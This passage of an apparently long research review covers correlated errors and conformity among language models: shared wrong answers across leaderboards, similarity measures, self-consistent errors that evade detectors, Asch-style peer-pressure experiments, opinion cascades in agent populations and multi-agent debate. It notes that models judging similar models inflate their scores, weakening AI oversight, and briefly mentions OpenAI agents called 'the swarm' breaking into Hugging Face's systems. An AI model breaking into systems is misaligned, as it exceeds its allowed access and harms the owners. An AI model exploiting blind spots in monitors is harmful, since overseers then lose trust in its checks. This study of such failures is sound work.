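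Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM. Models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one for which they had architecture data. These increases are small compared with the agreement between models with nothing obvious in common. More accurate models also agreed more on their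 errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared mistakes also make models bad at grading one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models got scores that were too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. This problem is especially severe when an organization uses one copy of a model to check another's work.

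The 60% figure does not measure how often two models fail on the same question, because it counts only the questions that both missed. It also does not show that they learned the same falsehood, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues point out this limitation. The models are also old by now. In a third part of the study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the newest of them date from late 2024.

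### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address a different difficulty. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

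CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two answers count as similar even if their top answers differ.

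Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, all released by early 2025, on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and on one of the two sets it did so in all fourteen subjects. The rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar material for this training. A comparison of models with different architectures suggested that architecture matters less than training data.

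In another experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a large Llama model correct on 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

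*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a specialized field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but with 15 models some of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, and a vote doesn't identify which model is right.

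### The same model, asked again

For an organization of copies, the most direct test is to ask one model the same question many times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did this with nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, all from 2024, on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's most likely answer was wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more answers from it. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

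Resampling followed by a vote removes an error if the right answer is still the one the model gives most often, which can be true even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of the copies give the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer will probably win in a large team. A self-consistent error is the opposite extreme, in which nearly all the copies give the same wrong answer.

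Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improved, a growing share of their remaining mistakes was the type that adding copies does not correct. The result covers only two model families from 2024 and might not hold for later ones.

Fifteen identical answers don't prove that a model never gives another. A model that answers differently one time in ten would still give 15 identical answers about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Tan and colleagues also sampled at a setting that keeps answers fairly close to the most likely one. More varied sampling, or copies with different instructions and documents, might produce a different answer.

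Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. One common detection method treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of error. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That failure is almost guaranteed by definition, since self-consistent errors involve no disagreement. But classifiers trained to detect mistakes from a model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though they don't rely on disagreement.

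Detection improved when it also drew on the internal activity of a second model processing the same answer, which suggests that these errors are partly peculiar to one model. More directly, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they looked only at questions both models had missed, whereas the Llama model may have known the answers to many of the questions the Qwen model missed. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which have more possible wrong answers.

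In tests that ask for numbers, extra copies can add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and compared repeated answers from each model. On each question, the answers varied almost independently around the model's average, but that average was usually well off the truth, and averaging more answers does not correct it. Across questions, the median correlation between errors ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 on the four question sets. At a correlation of 0.91, by the formula for the effective number of members, nine copies count as about 1.1 independent members. An audit flagged possible answer-key mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions, so such mistakes were not the main cause of the shared error.

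*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) suggests that copies with identical inputs do not become specialists by chance, for example in chemistry or law. It had two small models from 2024 answer the same 500 questions 100 times each. If a model answered one uncertain question correctly in a run, it was no more likely than in other runs to answer another question in the same subject correctly. The method would often miss an effect confined to a handful of questions.

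### Hard for everyone, or a gap in one lineage

AI models from unrelated lineages may fail together simply because some questions are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Joint failure therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a gap peculiar to the models that share it, and high agreement between them may result more from the test than from their training.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined this objection with the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues (who included Garg). They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty, then predicts how likely the person is to answer correctly. They then checked whether pairs of models still did better or worse than predicted on the same questions. They gave each answer option its own difficulty, so the predictions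 also accounted for wrong options that tempt everyone.

Jo and colleagues found strongly positive correlations when they treated all questions as equally difficult. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They were testing how much of the similarity difficulty could explain, while Goel and colleagues were testing whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity with accuracy. Goel and colleagues' result therefore only seems to conflict with this one. They found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

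*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026) agrees with this result but deserves less weight. It used records for 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation was −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. The work has not been peer reviewed, it lists a bot as co-author, and others cannot rerun every step from the public files. It compares only about 4% of the possible pairs of models, because few pairs had enough questions in common. When Zinner put 1,500 new questions to ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 between models of different families remained after the adjustment.

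These results do not rule out shared gaps among models, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the pool has the same gap, the questions it affects look hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the overlap the test should detect. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated because the adjustment treated their common mistakes as a sign of hard questions. The correlation among OpenAI's models emerged as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed. They got the same result with simple programs that predict people's incomes and whose similarity they could control.

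They also proved that for any pattern of joint right and wrong answers, however strongly correlated, one can choose probabilities for each question that make the models look independent given those probabilities. A correlation near zero after adjustment is therefore weak evidence of independence unless there is a separate reason to think the adjustment captures difficulty and not shared ignorance.

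A team of copies is the most extreme case. If a question's difficulty is the share of one model's answers that are wrong, its copies' errors are practically independent once difficulty is known, just as the small models' estimates varied almost independently around their average for each question. The adjusted correlation would be about zero however severe the model's blind spot. Answers from copies alone, however many, cannot show whether a question exposes a gap in their training or is hard for everyone.

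Members who do not know an answer should guess different answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Ignorance alone does not produce such agreement, although a tempting option or a mistaken answer key could.

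A model's training also seems to affect which questions it gets wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), on commonsense questions in which a conspicuous detail distracts from something essential. For example, a car wash may be close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too. Failures overlapped partly because weaker models missed questions that stronger ones could answer, but the blindspots of models with different training also differed in content as well as size.

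Asking other models can therefore help expose a gap in one lineage, but not a gap that all language models share. The two leaderboards contain answers only from language models, so a question that every model on them gets wrong may still be easy for a person who has taken a car to be washed.

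## Experiments in which AI agents see their peers' answers

When AI agents can read one another's answers, they may also agree on a mistake because some of them gave up a correct answer. There is a simple argument that copies of an AI model are safe from this. Janis described groupthink as members' effort to protect their self-esteem and peace of mind, and copies have no evident need for esteem. By this argument, copies may all have the same blind spots, but they have no reason to keep quiet about what they know.

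That copies lack the motive Janis described follows almost directly from the premises and reveals little about how they behave. The argument becomes useful if it also predicts that a copy with the right answer will keep it after seeing that its peers disagree. An operator deciding whether to let copies read one another's drafts needs to know whether that is true. Experimenters can test it by asking a model a question without showing it other answers, asking again with other answers shown, and counting how often it gives up a correct answer.

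### Which of Janis's causes AI agents can have

Most of the causes in Janis's model have a counterpart among AI agents that doesn't work through feelings, which makes the prediction less plausible. An operator can insulate agents from outside information or let them work without a methodical procedure, and copies of one model are more alike than the members of any committee. Many teams also have a counterpart to the directive leader, an orchestrating agent that divides up the work and combines the results.

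Bito and colleagues had models vote for a banana or an apple, and the results give some idea of how much influence a single participant can have. In one version, the prompt contained a record of earlier meetings in which one participant had spoken first, several others had agreed, and that participant's proposal had won. That participant now favoured the fruit that the model did not. Four of the six models switched to this participant's choice more often than to the choice of a participant with no such record. With three models, some of this influence extended to a stranger in a shirt of the same colour, though with another model the effect was reversed. An orchestrator has more authority than a popular colleague, so its preference might have more influence, but the experiment did not include one.

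The way a group is described to copies can have an effect similar to cohesion, even if the copies feel no attachment to the group. Bito and colleagues told models that their peers were either regular teammates they would keep working with or temporary collaborators they would not work with again. Four of the six models switched more often for regular teammates. One of the other two did not respond to any of these conditions, and the other already switched every time the ballot named each voter.

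Temporarily low self-esteem is harder to apply to AI agents. A copy whose notes record three failed attempts might be less confident in its next answer and more likely to adopt a peer's, but this is only a guess, and low confidence in an answer is not the same as low self-esteem. Directive leadership, by contrast, is among the easiest of Janis's causes to reproduce with agents, and in experiments on people it had clearer support than any of the others.

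### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's experiment to twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included Asch's line comparison (with lines drawn as rows of equals signs), school and college science questions, and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the experimenters gave it the question again in a fresh context, along with answers they had written for seven fictional "participants". All seven answers gave the letter of the same wrong option, without a reason.

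The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the participants' wrong option. Shared error cannot explain the switches, because the model had just answered every counted question correctly. Random sampling is also unlikely to explain them, because the software always chose the most likely next piece of text.

The models switched on 13.3% of the questions on average, so the prediction is false for them. One small model raised this average considerably by switching on 40.8% of the questions. The other eleven averaged about 10.8%, and none exceeded 16.9%.

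In further trials, the prompt assigned the model and the participants to groups. Every model did these trials with three kinds of label. With the first, it learned that it belonged to Group Blue and that the others belonged to Blue or Green, but not what the colours meant. With the second, it learned that some participants were AI assistants and some were people. With the third, it learned that some were models of its own family and some were GPT models from OpenAI. The table gives averages over the three kinds of label, beside the results of a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues cite for comparison.

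| Who gives the wrong answer | People | Models that answer at once | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without a label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Members of one's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Members of another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The labels moved the models in the same direction as they moved people, though the label for the models' own group had a much smaller effect. The comparison is rough because the models did nine different tasks and had already shown they could answer each question alone.

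The meaningless colours had one of the largest effects. Models in Group Blue followed a wrong Blue majority on 16.4% of the questions and a wrong Green majority on 4.2%. The lower figure is not a sign of better judgement, because a green label is no evidence that an answer is wrong, and a model that discounts Green participants may also ignore them when they are right. Groups can also create such labels themselves. Soffer and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 called themselves "the swarm".

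When the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), conformity to unlabelled participants fell by half, and most effects of the labels became too small to tell from chance. Part of this may be a general resistance to changing answers, even when the change would be correct. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiaming Qu and colleagues in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept a majority's answer when the majority was right.

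### Allies

In Asch's 1951 report, which Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, conformity fell from about 32% to about 5.5% when one ally gave the right answer. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven unlabelled participants give the right answer, the models' average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%.

An ally affected large and small models differently, which the average does not show. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less with an ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while five smaller models conformed more. As Soffer and colleagues added allies, the large models' conformity fell steadily, from 7.1% with none to 0.3% with four. The smaller models changed little until the right answers nearly outnumbered the wrong ones, as if they were following the majority.

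When participants had group labels and the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group made no difference, but an ally from the other group raised conformity to the wrong majority from 16.7% to 21.4%. The study's highest conformity rate, 35.8%, occurred when the model and the majority had a safety credential and the only participant with the right answer did not. An outsider who corrects a team of copies may therefore make them more likely to agree on the wrong answer, at least when they answer without reasoning.

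Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also found more conformity with larger majorities, and suggest that a single dissenter may increase it further. They had a model answer questions alongside six other agents. In one version, the six answered earlier questions correctly, which gave the model reason to trust them, and then all gave the same wrong answer. To reduce the majority, the researchers made some agents answer the current question correctly but the earlier ones incorrectly. A dissenter therefore also had a poor record, so the model could reasonably ignore it.

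Other studies Soffer and colleagues cite disagree about whether a dissenting peer reduces conformity. Xuan Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one peer giving the correct answer increased conformity in most models on multiple-choice questions. Alessandro Bellina and colleagues (2026) found that even a small share of correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks. Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less conformity when one peer gave a different wrong answer, much as Asch did. On present evidence, an operator can't assume that one objection will encourage other copies to keep a correct answer.

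Zhu and colleagues also showed that models conform more in subjects where they are less accurate and when they are less confident in their first answer. According to Bito and colleagues, Zhu's team let each model answer first and then showed it what a majority had said. Across 57 school and university subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that each of their twelve models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven.

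### Current models and close calls

Most of these results come from models that were one or two years old by the autumn of 2026. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to see which wrong or unusual answers they would follow.

The experimenters gave each model ten sentences with a missing word and had it fill each gap 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". They noted which other words the model used in at least 5% of its replies. They also had another model suggest words that fitted the gap but the tested model had never written. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word, and others were distant.

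The tested model then answered a multiple-choice question, again 100 times. The options were its favourite word, one of the other words and two fillers. Finally, it answered the same question after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had chosen whichever of the two words it had chosen less often.

When ten participants gave a word that the model had sometimes used itself, the share of the model's replies giving that word rose by 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for a word with a similar meaning that the model had never used, and did not rise for a word with a distant meaning. All six models conformed when the word was plausible. When the model had used both words, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73 points). Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference on average, which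 resembles Asch's finding that majorities larger than three added little conformity.

Peers' answers seem to sway models mainly when the choice is close. If a model treated its peers' agreement on an answer as four-to-one evidence for it, an answer it had considered 40% likely would become about 73% likely, but one it had considered 0.1% likely would rise only to 0.4%. The figures fit this account but do not prove that models weigh evidence this way, because any steady push towards the majority would also change close choices more than clear ones.

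Several words could properly fill each gap, so a model that switched did not necessarily make a mistake. Current models might therefore do better than Soffer and colleagues' models when they know the answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also point out that a group could get around this resistance by moving a model to a distant answer in small, plausible steps instead of pressing for it directly. They did not test this, but a long discussion among agents could produce such a drift without anyone intending it.

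### Populations of copies

When the peers are live agents, each can move towards the others, and a small initial majority can grow. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied this in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Groups of copies chose between two options and had no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random opinion. A program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others' current opinions and asked which option it supported.

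In groups of 50, the agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations. Those running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Nearly all the models' choices fitted one formula. Let *m* be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

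P(*m*) = ½ × [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 an agent in effect tosses a coin. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents favour the first opinion, so that *m* = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, which is roughly its share of the group. With β = 3.75, a value that matches how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agreed, it does so about 82% of the time. A chance majority then attracts more agents, which makes it larger still.

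Larger groups need a stronger majority force to agree, but the measured force mostly weakened as groups grew. Each model therefore had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still strong enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they considered.

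The groups were large, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the estimate for the largest GPT-4 Turbo group rests on a single run. The title's comparison with human scale uses an estimate of how many relationships people can maintain, not results from groups of people doing the same task. More importantly, neither option was better than the other, and the prompt contained only other agents' choices. Following the majority is sensible in that situation, as it is when drivers have to settle on a side of the road. The study shows that copies will reach unanimity without being told to agree, but it does not show that they will do so against their better judgement.

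In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the agents did have preferences to override. The study used nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "gun control" against "gun rights" to "cats" against "dogs". The formula now needs a second number, *h*, for the model's own leaning towards one of the opinions:

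P(*m*) = ½ × [tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

A model with β = 3 and *h* = 0.4, for example, chooses the opinion it leans towards about 92% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only about 3% of the time when all the others hold the opposite opinion. A group of such agents that starts from an even split will almost always settle on the opinion they lean towards. But a group that starts with nearly everyone holding the opposite opinion can stay there for a very long time, even though each agent would usually choose differently if the group were evenly divided.

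At β = 3, this can happen for any leaning smaller than about 0.43. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the corresponding range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The simulations matched the theory. From an even split, 50 agents running on Gemma always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started out favouring "biological sex classification", almost every run ended with the whole group favouring it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma agents chose renewable energy whatever the starting split.

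A temporary minority or majority of stubborn agents can have a lasting effect. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents who always supported the second of two opinions about gender to a group of 50, and later removed them. By then the group had switched to that opinion, and it did not switch back. Its members did not remember the stubborn agents, but they still saw the majority those agents had created. For some opinion pairs, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group would be enough.

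Most of these pairs have no agreed right answer, so the university press notice on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, goes too far in saying that such groups can make wrong decisions. The study uses "misalignment" to mean a departure from the opinion that the same agents would have reached from an even split. The conditions also made conformity easy, because agents used little or no reasoning, kept no memory, and could not see which opinion they had last supported. A copy at work can usually see its own notes and test results, so it has something to weigh against the majority's opinion, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students did once they had written down an answer.

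The size of a group affects both whether it agrees and which option it agrees on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had AI copies play a game in which two agents at a time each name one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent can see its last five encounters. To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

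Populations of 24 agents sometimes amplified a slight individual preference and sometimes developed a strong preference where single copies had none, rather than simply adopting the word that most copies would have picked alone. For the pair "her" and "his", copies of all four models started with nearly the same leaning, but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

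Some populations reversed the preference of their members. A single copy of Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more settled on "gay". For a given model and pair of words, all populations above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

Flint and colleagues' agents were told to score points by matching a partner, so their convergence is unsurprising. As with the opinion pairs, neither word is a mistake. The reversal still matters for predicting what a team of copies will decide, because a large team may reach a different answer from the one suggested by a test of one copy or a small pilot team. The separate-answer baseline shows how the copies answered beforehand, which does not always predict what they will agree on.

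### Why a model that needs no approval might conform

One possible cause is that developers refine their models using people's ratings of answers. People often rate agreement highly, which can make a model too ready to agree with its user, and this habit might extend to peers. Soffer and colleagues doubt that it does, because the ratings reward pleasing the person who asked, and another agent in the conversation is a third party. Agreeableness also doesn't explain why a model would agree less with a Green participant than with an unlabelled one. And it should make models follow human majorities more than AI ones, but they followed wrong AI majorities on 17.4% of questions and wrong human ones on 11.8%.

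This is a good argument against agreeableness as the source of the label effects, but it applies less to the 13.3% of questions on which models followed participants who had no label. All twelve models had gone through further training to follow instructions, so the experiment could not compare them with a model that lacked this training.

Soffer and colleagues think the label effects most likely come from human writing, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers. A model that learned to predict such text can reproduce the behaviour without having the motive. They cite Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that models already favoured an in-group before any refinement. Imitation would also explain why Bito and colleagues' models voted differently when the ballot named them. But it does not explain everything. An ally eases the pressure on people to conform, and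 a good imitation of people should include that effect, yet most models in the experiment showed little or none of it.

Imitation could also make the experiments misleading. Training data presumably include many descriptions of Asch's study and of experiments with arbitrary groups. Soffer and colleagues' prompts told the model that it was taking part in a study, then listed participants who all gave the same odd answer. A model might reproduce a famous result because the prompt resembles the original experiment. If so, it might conform less, or differently, when the same disagreement comes up in ordinary work.

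Models may instead treat their peers' answers as evidence, which is called informational influence. Several results support this. Models conform more on questions that are hard for them. Five of Bito and colleagues' six models switched more often when the prompt said that their peers had seen the room and recorded its colours and lighting. Models also conform less when they are made to reason first, which gives them more to base an answer on than a first impression.

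But if the models are weighing evidence, they weigh it badly. The colours blue and green have no bearing on who is right, and a safety credential has little bearing on a science question. Yet a wrong majority with the credential raised conformity to 19.6%, even when the prompt did not say whether the model had the credential too. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so a model should also give less weight to agreement within its own family. In the trials with family labels, ten of the twelve models followed a majority of their own family more often than an unlabelled one, although the average increase could be due to chance. The models followed a wrong majority of GPT models on only 6.9% of questions, clearly less than the 13.3% for unlabelled participants.

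The simplest explanation for conformity would be repetition. A language model continues text, so seven lines that end in "C" may make another "C" more likely, whoever wrote them. This would fit the smaller models' apparent vote counting. But conformity ranged from 4.2% to 16.4% across the lists with Blue, Green and no labels, even though they repeated the wrong letter equally often. Repetition alone should also make ten participants more persuasive than five, and for the newer models they mostly were not. A direct test would be to tell a model that the same seven letters came from a random generator and see whether it still switched.

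There may be no single explanation for why agents adopt their peers' answers. Bito and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B when a named ballot put pressure on it and when its peers had extra information. The two conditions changed the activity in different directions in roughly the first 25 processing stages. The changes became much more alike in the last five, perhaps because both conditions lead to the same kind of output. The analysis covers one model and the researchers describe it as unfinished, but it fits the idea that social pressure and information produce the same answer through different internal processes.

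### What the missing need for esteem does change

The argument from esteem is right that copies lack one cause of human conformity, which could be why their conformity figures are lower. Labeling the majority as the participant's own group raised conformity by 26 points among people and about 3 among models. Soffer and colleagues suggest that a habit learned from text is easier to override than an evolved drive, which would explain why asking models to reason removes so much of their conformity. A copy also has no friendship or career to lose. If a named ballot or a performance review changes its vote, the pressure comes from a sentence in the prompt, which the operator can remove.

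The argument fails because the need for approval is not the only reason to give way. A copy can drop a correct answer because it takes the others' agreement as evidence, or because its training text shows people doing so. Self-esteem can also protect a correct answer, as it may have done for the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment who had written their answers down. A copy may be easier to persuade because it lacks self-esteem.

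Copies may also be more easily swayed by one another than experiments with scripted peers suggest. If a model reliably gives an answer, seven out of eight copies with the same inputs will seldom reject it. A seven-to-one split is likely only if the model usually gets the question wrong and one copy gets it right by chance, or if one copy has a document that the others lack. In both cases, the majority has made a mistake that the model tends to make, so the dissenting copy will probably find it plausible. The models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiments moved furthest towards answers of that kind. If the same is true of questions of fact, conformity will remove correct answers mainly when very few copies have them.

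## Experiments that separate the two causes in groups of AI copies

Soffer and colleagues' design rules out shared error, so it cannot show how often each cause makes a real team of copies fail. Measuring that requires live copies that may be wrong from the start and may also change their answers after reading one another's.

Multi-agent debate allows both groupthink and shared blind spots. Several AI agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own, and vote after a fixed number of rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that this procedure improved models' answers to reasoning and factual questions, and developers have since adopted it in the hope that agents will catch one another's mistakes. It is also useful for studying group error, because the agents' separate first-round answers serve as a baseline.

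### One question through a debate

Suppose ten copies of a model must calculate how many hours a hospital's records will be unavailable during a move to new software. The right answer is 14, but a copy that misses one easily overlooked step in the plan gets 12. In the first round, four copies answer 14, five answer 12 and one answers 16. Each copy then reads the other nine answers. By the last round, only one copy still answers 14, and the other nine answer 12.

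Five of the nine wrong answers were there from the start, so they belong to the shared-error route. Three came from copies that gave up the right answer. The last came from the copy that began with 16, which also conformed, but its switch didn't lose the team a right answer. The team would have chosen 12 even without a debate, by five votes to four. But the debate made the vote nine to one, and an operator who might have checked the plan after a close vote probably won't after that one.

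This count still overstates the peers' influence, because a language model may also change its answer when simply asked to think again. An experimenter can allow for this by having ten more copies revise their answers alone. If one in four of the copies that started with the right answer also drops it, peer influence accounts for about two of the three losses.

### Ten copies and two controls

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, made this comparison with teams of ten copies over three rounds. They used three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the teams on GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

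In the debates, each copy read its nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and a shortened version of their reasoning. In one control, each copy revised its answer after seeing only its own previous one. In the other, copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of extra text that contains no opinion on the question. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the team's final vote was right.

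| Test and model | Debate | Irrelevant text | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never did better than revision alone, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen's copies did better on GSM-Hard after reading about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the same problem, perhaps because they picked up some useful arithmetic.

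Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways the damage happens. In "sycophantic conformity", copies adopt the most common answer from the previous round, at a rate of up to 85.5% (Qwen on MMLU-Hard). In "contextual fragility", copies abandon right answers after seeing their peers' reasoning, as Ministral's copies did with up to 70.0% of their right answers on GSM-Hard. In "consensus collapse", at least one copy gives the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. The share of problems that at least one copy solved exceeded the share that the team got right by as much as 32.3 percentage points, also for Ministral on GSM-Hard.

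The 85.5% figure overstates conformity, because it appears to include copies that already held the most common answer. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 87.2% of Qwen's copies agreed on an answer before they had read anything from one another. There is a clearer sign of influence on GSM-Hard, where agreement among Qwen's copies rose from 58.4% to 73.0% when they revised alone and to 83.5% when they debated.

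Ministral's 70% is a real loss of right answers, but most of it does not look like conformity. If its copies had been following one another, they should have ended up agreeing more, but they agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after revision alone (55.2%). Irrelevant text also reduced the team's accuracy by 17 points, compared with about 28 for debate, so much of the damage seems to come from distraction, which is neither groupthink nor a shared blind spot. Distraction may still harm an operator's results when copies read long messages from one another.

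The gap behind "consensus collapse" is even weaker evidence about peer influence. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger for all three models when copies revised alone than when they debated. Llama's gap, for example, was 41.7 points after revision alone and 24.3 after debate. When ten copies choose among four options, at least one will often pick the right answer by luck, especially if the copies do not influence one another.

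When a team does worse than copies revising alone, even though its copies correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandon right ones, Bertalanič and Fortuna also infer that the vote must be at fault. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, those rates were 18.9% and 12.9%. But the first is a percentage of the copies that were wrong, and the second is a percentage of the copies that were right. If 60 of 100 copies start out right, about 8 of them switch to a wrong answer and about 8 of the other 40 switch to the right one, so the number of right answers stays about the same.

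In general, let *p* be the share of copies that are right, *v* the rate at which they lose right answers, and *r* the rate at which they correct wrong ones. After another round, the share is

*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

which is an improvement only if *p* is below *r* / (*r* + *v*). For Qwen that limit is about 59%, and after the third round 59.9% of its copies were right. At that level, further rounds at the same rates would not help, however the team voted.

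### Failures that began before the debate

Teams of Ministral copies debated 100 GSM-Hard problems three times each and got 238 of the 300 wrong. About 117 of these failures were already present in the first round, when no copy had the right answer. In the other 121 or so, at least one copy had the right answer in that round.

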